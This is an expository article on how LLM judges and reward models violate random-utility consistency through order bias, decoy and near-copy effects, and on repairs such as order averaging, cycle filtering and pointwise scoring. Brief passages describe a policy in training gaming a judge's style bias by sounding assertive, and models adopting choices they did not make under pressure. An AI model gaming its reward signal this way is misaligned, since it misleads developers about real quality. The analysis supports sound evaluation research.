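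The label also depends on which third response the developer happened to sample. A flawed copy of x might have moved the gap the other way, and if both kinds of copy are equally common, their effects may largely cancel. But a system that often leaves a step out of its long answers and rarely spoils its short ones would produce more decoys for its complete long answers than for its short ones, and the reward model could then learn to favour length.

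### Near-copies can reverse the scores without breaking random utility

Xu and colleagues show that a much milder violation can reverse a reward model's ranking. In their example, 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer the other, and nobody cares which response of their preferred kind they get. These preferences obey regularity and break only IIA, like those in the earlier near-copy example.

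When a menu has two responses of the popular kind and one of the other kind, the popular responses split their supporters and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. The ranked-choice loss therefore scores the less popular kind higher by ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. With labels from pairs, its score would have been lower by ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41.

Their general result covers menus of m responses drawn from a policy that writes the popular kind with probability ζ. With enough data, training drives the policy entirely to the unpopular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

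F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵐ) / (1 − ζᵐ − (1 − ζ)ᵐ).

F(ζ) is the average share of popular responses on menus that contain both kinds. For pairs it is always one half, so the majority wins. For menus of four, it is 0.66 if the policy already writes the popular kind 80% of the time, so a 60% majority loses. In simulations with these proportions, the policy also learned to write what most people wanted when trained on pairs, and the opposite when trained on larger menus.

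The researchers then trained real reward models, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on responses to one question: "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also served as the annotator and was instructed to choose an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of the size of the menu.

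When each menu had one answer from each system, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher, and it predicted about 70% of the choices on new pairs. When each menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%. IIA predicts this reversal because three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

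This is direct evidence that menu-dependent labels can reverse a reward model, though it comes from one question and a deliberately lopsided menu. The team trained policies only in the simulations. The experiment also limits what a developer can conclude from a test of random utility, since a judge can pass every such test and still produce labels that distort a Bradley–Terry reward model.

Pairwise labels do not fully remove the problem, because scores depend on which pairs are in the dataset. In a synthetic experiment from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained with only options R and B almost always produced B, the majority's choice. When the dataset also included a third option, G, the policy almost always produced R. A voting rule based on majority comparisons chose B in both cases.

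### Judges that compare a policy's own responses

Many recent training methods have no separate reward model. A judge compares several responses that the current policy wrote to the same prompt, and the results become the rewards. The judge's violations of random utility then affect training directly, because no scalar model averages them over many prompts.

The comparisons take several forms.

- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model from Nvidia whose training arranged 16 responses in a circle. The judge compared neighbours, so each response appeared twice, in different positions.
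- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs.
- *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also describes an all-pairs method. It scores each pair in both orders and averages a response's scores over its 2(n − 1) comparisons, where n is the number of responses.
- *ArenaRL* (2026) runs tournaments within the group, again scoring both orders.

Showing the judge only pairs prevents a third response from influencing a verdict, but a reward based on average win rate can still depend on which responses are in the group. Suppose x beats y 55% of the time, x beats z 50% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time. These probabilities fit a mixture of rankings. In a group of all three, x has an average win rate of 52.5% and y has 57.5%, so y gets the higher reward even though x beats it more often than not. Without z, x would get the higher reward. With a Bradley–Terry judge, average win rates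 always follow the scores, so adding z could not reverse the order of x and y.

When a judge chooses from larger menus, its own menu effects also enter the training signal. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample eight responses to each research question, shuffle them and divide them into groups of two or four. The judge picks one winner from each pair, or two from each group of four. Winners earn a point and advance, and the tournament runs up to eight times. Yang and colleagues warn that the reward cannot track progress, because the comparison set changes with the sampling, the grouping and the policy itself.

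Responses from one policy are often near-copies or flawed versions of each other, which are the conditions for similarity and decoy effects. Suppose 60% of people prefer one style, and a developer keeps refitting the scores to single choices from menus of four responses written by the current policy. Xu and colleagues' formula suggests that the popular style would score higher only until it made up about 68% of the policy's responses. Beyond that point, choices of the popular style would be split among so many near-copies that the other style would score higher. The popular style's share would therefore hover around 68%, and the policy would not settle on the style most people prefer.

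Group comparison can nevertheless produce good policies. On a benchmark of research reports, the untrained policy scored 32.1. After two rounds of training, the best tournament with groups of four reached 55.1 and the best with groups of two reached 55.0, compared with 50.6 for rewards based on all pairs. Averaged over the five repeat counts tested, groups of four scored 51.6 and groups of two scored 52.0, so the larger groups did no visible harm.

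That comparison is too noisy to rule out a moderate effect. Extra repeats should only make the rewards more precise, yet with groups of four, the score was 53.6 for two repeats, 46.0 for three and 55.1 for eight. In these results, the model that judged the training responses also graded the final reports. If a decoy effect had taught the policy a style that this judge overrates, that style would have raised the benchmark score.

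### Is there a preference to learn?

Developers could draw two opposite conclusions from these violations. One is that a judge whose choices violate random utility has no fixed preference, so a model trained on its labels is learning from artefacts of how the question was posed. The other is that the violations affect only near-ties, where either answer would do, and average out over a large dataset.

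The first conclusion is too strong for order effects. A judge with a gap of 1 and an order term of 2 still has a preference, and judging the pair in both orders recovers its direction. Order effects also have a natural neutral point, because each response can take each slot equally often.

Menu effects have no such neutral point. If y loses to x when only the two are compared but beats it when z is present, neither menu obviously reveals the judge's real preference. A developer can decide to use the pairwise result, for example because users will see only one answer and never a flawed copy beside it, but that is a choice about what the score should mean, and collecting more data would not settle it.

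*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) presents evidence that preferences about AI responses are less settled than is assumed in training. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained some of their choices. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, an effect known as choice blindness.

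Wu also told fifteen language models that they had picked the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the first reply contained a label but no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Under explicit social pressure to change their answers, the median model did so 91% of the time.

These results show that people and models can defend choices they did not make, but not that the original choices were arbitrary. Someone may have a stable preference and a poor memory of what they clicked. A judge that labels each pair in a fresh call is not told what it supposedly chose.

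The argument that the violations are harmless starts with the size of their effects. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also reports that position bias is strongest on close pairs. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) found only a weak association of 0.047 between position and rank in 15,000 rankings of five responses. This suggests that no position had a large overall advantage, although larger effects could have cancelled out in the average.

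Reward models also tolerate many random errors in their training labels. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the human labels on 160,800 pairs of responses, then trained reward models on them. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. From fitted curves, Wu estimated that halving the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses would take flipping 16% of labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion.

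But much of the damage did not show up in accuracy. As the share of flipped labels rose to 30%, the correlation between a response's score and its length grew from 0.16 to 0.29. Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, and graded the choices with a reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit over a random pick declined as more labels were flipped, and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

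Errors on near-ties were the most harmful. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the training signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact.

However, Wu's flips are more severe than a randomised order effect. The experiment reversed the label on every close pair, so those labels were consistently wrong. When both orders are equally common, the equivalent flip rate is always below 50%, which weakens the signal on a close pair but doesn't reverse it. The experiment better represents a fixed order that keeps putting the better response in the unfavoured slot.

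Near-ties may also be more common in training than in ordinary tests, because both responses come from the same policy. Some training methods then magnify small differences in score. The tournament that Yang and colleagues use rescales its points so that the highest-scoring response in the group gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0. GRPO, their reinforcement learning method, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Slots, groupings or chance can therefore give eight equally good responses very different rewards. These errors average out over many prompts only if they are unrelated to what the responses contain.

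Whether the errors are related to the text matters more than whether they fall on near-ties. A reward model can learn an error that goes with a style, a length or a source, and more labels reinforce it. Fixed orders and one-sided decoys produce such errors, while a random order produces errors unrelated to the text, which the model can't learn. A reward model could even learn menu effects that cancel on average, as Jev's mostly did, if features of the messages predict their direction.

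### What nobody has measured

None of these studies trains a policy on order-inconsistent labels from a real judge and compares it with a policy trained on corrected labels for the same responses. The training methods above generally randomise the order, balance it or average over it from the start. This is sensible, but it removes the effect such an experiment would need to measure.

Experiments on label noise usually flip labels artificially. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips 0%, 20% or 40% of them. *ABC-Align* (2026) flips 5% to 20% in its main reward-model experiment, and also tests a real AI labeller whose labels differ from people's mainly on response style. This second test is closer to what a decoy or a fixed order might do to the labels, but its errors came from neither.

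The Oppenheimer experiment comes closest to a direct test of menu effects, but it tests near-copies rather than decoys. A direct test would label the same pairs of responses three times: alone, beside a flawed copy of one response, and beside a flawed copy of the other. It would then train a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, and have people or an unrelated judge compare the results. Repeating this with one fixed order, the opposite order and a random order would measure the harm from order effects.

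A judge's results on swap or regularity tests cannot replace such an experiment, because even its accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing at five sizes, some to reason before answering and others to answer directly. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with a larger reference model more often than the direct judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the reference model gave a higher rating to the best version of the policy trained with the direct judge.

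Raychev and colleagues showed each judge the pairs in both orders and discarded those whose two verdicts cancelled out, so ordinary order reversals cannot explain the result. Their reference model also answered directly, which may have favoured judges of the same type. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the resulting policies and chose the story from a policy trained by the direct judges in 42 of them, too few to confirm the advantage.

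## Choosing a repair

A developer can change what the judge sees, correct its labels afterwards or retrain it. The table lists the main options.

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | The advantage of a slot | Menu effects | Extra calls |
| Discarding reversed pairs | Order effects in the labels that remain | Menu effects | Extra calls and lost close pairs |
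| Fitting an order term | Order effects, even in unbalanced data | Menu effects | Reliance on Bradley–Terry |
| Filtering cyclic labels | Some preference cycles | Menu effects | Comparing all pairs in a group |
| Training on both orders | Part of the order effect | Menu effects | Labelled pairs and access to the judge's weights |
| Penalising inconsistency | Whatever the penalty measures | Everything else | Many test questions, unproven results |
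| Pointwise scoring | Order and menu effects between responses | Biases within the scoring prompt | Ties |

### Averaging over orders

Judging a pair in both orders takes two calls instead of one. A menu of three responses has 6 orders and a menu of four has 24, but rotating the list puts every response in every slot with three or four calls. Averaging over orders does not remove decoy effects, because the decoy is on the menu in every order. It also shrinks margins and can hide violations of random utility.

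Choosing one order at random for each pair gives the same average label as judging both orders, without the extra call, but the labels are noisier. With a true gap of 1 and an order term of 2, averaging one verdict from each order gives about half the variance of averaging two verdicts in random orders. A developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs may still prefer to judge twice as many pairs once each.

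### Discarding reversed pairs

Some developers keep a label only if the same response wins in both orders. In the logit model with gap θ and order term γ, the odds of x winning are e^(θ+γ) when it comes first and e^(θ−γ) when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that x rather than y wins both are the product of these odds, e^(2θ).

The order term cancels even if it differs from pair to pair, whereas order averaging can misrank responses when the term varies. But the log-odds in the remaining labels are twice the true gap, so these labels overstate how strongly the judge prefers the winner. The next table uses an order term of 2.

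| True gap | Pairs kept | x's share of kept labels | x's share with order averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 88% | 61% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 4 | 88% | 99.97% | 94% |

At a gap of 1, each label kept takes about seven calls. Discarding also removes most close pairs from the dataset, although a policy's own responses are often close. If the judge's order effect is stronger on long responses, discarding removes those too, and the reward model learns mainly from short ones.

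Discarding reversed pairs does less harm for a leaderboard. Each system wins once in a reversed pair, so dropping the pair cannot change which of two systems is ahead. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, X's win rate is 55% with order averaging and 57% (40 out of 70) after discarding.

### Fitting an order term

For each judge, *DIAL* estimates a score for every system and one term for the order effect, as in the logit model above. The researchers then drop the order term and rank the systems by score.

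This is like averaging the two orders' log-odds instead of their probabilities, so the gaps don't shrink. Averaged probabilities also generally don't fit Bradley–Terry. Suppose the order term is 2, x leads y by 1, and y leads z by 1. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 0.45 for each of those pairs and 1.05 for x against z, but in a single set of scores the x–z gap would be the sum of the other two, 0.90.

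The model can sometimes estimate the order term even if every pair appears in only one order. Suppose A comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the log-odds for the first system in each pair cancels all the scores and leaves three times the order term. Any three systems compared with each other allow such an estimate, whatever the order within each pair, because three order terms with plus or minus signs cannot cancel.

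However, this relies on Bradley–Terry being true. If a judge really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the cycle appears in the same calculation as a preference for the first slot. Showing some pairs in both orders would reveal the mistake.

The researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human comparisons, including Chatbot Arena. For a stress test, they took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the judgments made in the swapped order. They also added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time. Predictions of human preferences stayed stable with the order term but got worse without it.

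Using one constant order term per judge simplifies the problem, because order effects differ between tasks and between close and distant pairs. In simulations where the order effect varied strongly from pair to pair, the rank correlation with the true human ranking fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. The model also leaves out ties, and it has no term for a third response, so it cannot correct decoy effects.

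*DIAL* treats agreement with people as a separate problem. After removing the order effects, it uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking. When the researchers used all the human labels available for fitting, a statistical test rejected the judges' overall ranking as a match for human preferences in every usable split of the non-English Chatbot Arena prompts. A ranking fitted only to judgments on those prompts passed every time.

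### Filtering cyclic labels

A developer who trains a judge on another judge's verdicts can first remove the verdicts that contribute to cycles. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each question.

1. The original judge compares every pair of responses in both orders. If the verdict reverses, the pair counts as a tie.
2. An algorithm finds groups of responses connected by loops of preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x.
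3. Within each group, the method ranks the responses by their number of wins, counting ties as wins for both.
4. It keeps only the verdicts that agree with the resulting order.

Step 1 takes 182 calls for a question with 14 responses. The filter removed about 20% of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues then trained small Qwen2.5 judges on the full and filtered data. The share of responses caught in loops fell from 64.3% to 50.5% on average. Removing 20% of the verdicts at random had little effect, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

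Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. That benchmark has two responses per question, so it cannot show whether the judge got better at ranking three or more responses.

The loop measure also includes some order effects. If x beats y but the judge's choice in each of the other two pairs reverses when the order is swapped, those pairs count as ties. The ties then connect all three responses in a loop, even though the judge never chose in a cycle.

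A cycle in single verdicts also does not show that the judge violates random utility. The earlier judge with probabilities of 0.6 around the cycle passes the test, but if it judges each pair once, its three verdicts form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). The filter therefore removes ordinary variation along with real inconsistency, and it may push a judge that balances several criteria towards a single ranking.

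### Training a judge on both orders

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train judges to reason before giving a verdict. The training data are 22,000 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The worse response has a wrong answer if the request is a maths question, and otherwise answers an altered version of the request. In one version of the training, the judge sees each pair in both orders and gets a reward only if it is right both times.

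The table shows the results for judges based on Llama 3.1 8B. PPE Correctness contains responses to tasks with checkable answers, and JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs. The last column counts reversals for pairwise judges and equal scores for pointwise ones.

| Judge | Consistently right: PPE / JudgeBench | Reversed or tied: PPE / JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 30.2% / 32.3% | 44.1% / 37.4% |
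| Pairwise, trained on one random order | 38.3% / 36.6% | 36.7% / 32.9% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% / 42.0% | 36.8% / 27.7% |
| Pairwise, reward only if right in both | 43.9% / 45.4% | 28.7% / 26.0% |
| Pointwise, before training | 42.9% / 46.3% | 25.1% / 26.9% |
| Pointwise, trained on the same pairs | 53.8% / 57.7% | 9.4% / 8.0% |

Training the judge on both orders did not reduce reversals on PPE, but the joint reward did. The judge still reversed its verdict on more than a quarter of pairs in both tests.

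On PPE, the joint reward made the judge more consistent without making its individual verdicts more accurate. Accuracy in each order stayed between 58% and 59%. The judge was right in both orders more often, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders also rose, from about 24% to 27%. On JudgeBench, that share fell slightly, from about 30% to 29%.

The reward has to depend on whether the judge's verdict is correct. If a judge were rewarded only for giving the same verdict twice, it could learn to pick the longer response every time. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this because they know which response in each pair is better, but that is harder to establish when both responses are good and close in quality. Their training also uses only pairs, so their results provide no evidence about decoys.

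*DIAL* cites two newer attempts to train biases out of judges, including FairJudge (2026).

### Penalising inconsistent choices

Consistency training can cover more than response order. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing and training language models with theorems that state exactly when a set of answers could come from a rational agent. The model answers many invented choice problems, and a formula converts its inconsistencies into a penalty, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

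The simplest version uses probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. Someone who bets equal amounts against both is guaranteed a profit of 5 cents per dollar staked. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar, here 0.05. It is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Andrews describes similar penalties for dividing a budget among goods and for investing under uncertainty.

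None of these penalties directly covers an AI judge choosing from menus. The Block–Marschak conditions would suit that task because, like the conditions behind these penalties, they are both necessary and sufficient. They hold exactly when some mixture of rankings would produce the judge's choice probabilities. A new penalty could measure the distance from those probabilities to the nearest such mixture. But a judge could reduce that distance to zero by choosing uniformly at random from every menu, so training would also need to reward accuracy.

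Andrews reports no training experiment of his own, but he cites others in which training made models' probability estimates more coherent. He would include reworded and reordered versions of each problem, so that inconsistencies between them also add to the penalty. He warns that coherence is not enough for good behaviour, because a model can consistently pursue a terrible goal.

### Scoring each response alone

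In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each response in a separate call, so the other responses are not in its prompt. If the developer then picks the response with the highest score, the choices fit a random utility model by construction.

1. Each response has a fixed distribution of scores, because the judge's prompt is the same whatever else is on the menu.
2. One independent draw from each distribution gives a set of scores, which ranks all the responses.
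3. The developer picks the response that ranks highest among those on the menu. This is the definition of a random utility model.

Breaking ties with a random ranking drawn independently of the menu preserves the result, but breaking them by slot may not. Suppose x and y always tie for the highest score, and the first one listed wins. If y is listed first when only x and y are on the menu, but x is listed first once z is added, x's share rises from 0 to 1.

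The argument also fails if the judge scores several responses in one prompt, because then their scores can influence each other.

Pointwise scoring can produce majority cycles. Suppose x scores 2, 4 or 9, y scores 1, 6 or 8, and z scores 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each five times in nine. Averaging many scores for each response removes the cycle, since all three have a mean of 5.

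For large groups, scoring alone is also cheaper. Sixteen responses need 16 calls, compared with 240 to judge every pair in both orders.

A drawback of scoring responses separately is that many get the same score. Tripathi and colleagues tested four judges on pairs of responses that followed formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared the responses directly. A tie was the right answer here, but equal scores are a problem when responses differ slightly and the scores are too coarse to show it.

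Averaging scores from several calls for each response can help, as Whitehouse and colleagues found. Their trained pointwise judge also produced far fewer ties than Tripathi's experiment did, though they counted ties on pairs where one response was better. It outperformed the pairwise judges of the same size in the table above. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the advantage on PPE was smaller, with the pointwise judge scoring 65.0% and the pairwise judge 61.2%. Both scored 60.0% on JudgeBench.

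Style also influenced pointwise scores less than direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the chat response each judge had rejected from a pair, making it sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but 9% of the time when they scored responses separately. Order effects are unlikely to explain the gap, because the direct comparisons combined both orders.

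Coarse scores could hide some changes of preference, but another experiment suggests this is not the whole explanation. The researchers took responses that broke one or more formatting instructions and made them more assertive. In direct comparisons, the judges then picked the better response much less often, especially when the other response broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy hardly changed when they scored each response separately.

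The style result is a separate reason to prefer pointwise scoring. A judge that always prefers assertive responses can have perfectly stable rankings and therefore satisfy random utility.

### Position bias in the list of scores

A pointwise judge often sees a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open-weight judges to see whether the order of that list matters. It rotated a five-point list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 28% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

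When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, their order can also affect the scores. Changing the order moved the average score on one criterion by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

These biases can change which response wins. When the researchers averaged scores over ten list orders instead of using one fixed order, the top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from ties, because averaging produces finer scores than the whole numbers a judge gives under one order.

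A biased rubric may produce poor scores, but the proof above still holds. The choices fit random utility if the list has the same order in every call, or a random order that does not depend on the menu.

Averaging over a few random list orders is the simplest remedy. When this improved a judge's agreement with people, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples of the highest and lowest scores reduced the bias by about a third.

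### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to train a reward model with a judge that picks the best of four responses. The judge's test results are as follows.

- **Swap test:** swapping a pair changes 22% of verdicts, and repeating the question without a swap changes 8%. The first slot wins twice on 17% of pairs and the second slot on 5%.
- **Third-response test:** y wins 58% of the time beside a flawed copy of itself, and x wins 54% beside a flawed copy of itself. Each menu has 1,600 answers, and the flawed copies keep to the same slots.

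The shares in the third-response test add up to 1.12, nearly seven standard errors above the limit of 1. A slot preference cannot explain this, so averaging over orders won't fix it. The developer should stop showing the judge four responses at once.

That leaves comparing pairs or scoring each response separately. Four responses form six pairs, which take 12 calls to compare in both orders. Separate scoring could use the same number of calls to score each response three times, with the rubric in a different random order each time. The developer tries both methods on 300 new human-labeled pairs and repeats the style test.

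| Result | Pairs in both orders | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 63% |
| Wrong | 16% | 21% |
| Reversed or tied | 22% | 16% |
| Accuracy, counting reversals and ties as half right | 73% | 71% |
| Switches to the rejected response after a style rewrite | 30% | 10% |

The difference in accuracy is too small to matter with 300 pairs, but the difference in the style test is large. A policy in training could exploit that weakness by learning to sound assertive, so I would choose separate scores and leave tied pairs out of the reward model's data. If the style results had been similar, I would have chosen pairs in both orders, because they produced fewer clear errors.

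Discarding the reversed pairs would make the pairwise judge look better without correcting any of its errors. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 79% (62 out of 78), but it would still be wrong on the same 16% of the original pairs.

Separate scores have the same problem on the 21% of pairs where they favour the worse response. If the judge mistakes length for quality, for example, it may do so in every order, on every menu and in every repeat. A judge that always picked the longest response would pass every consistency test, and only a comparison with human labels or known answers would show that it was wrong.
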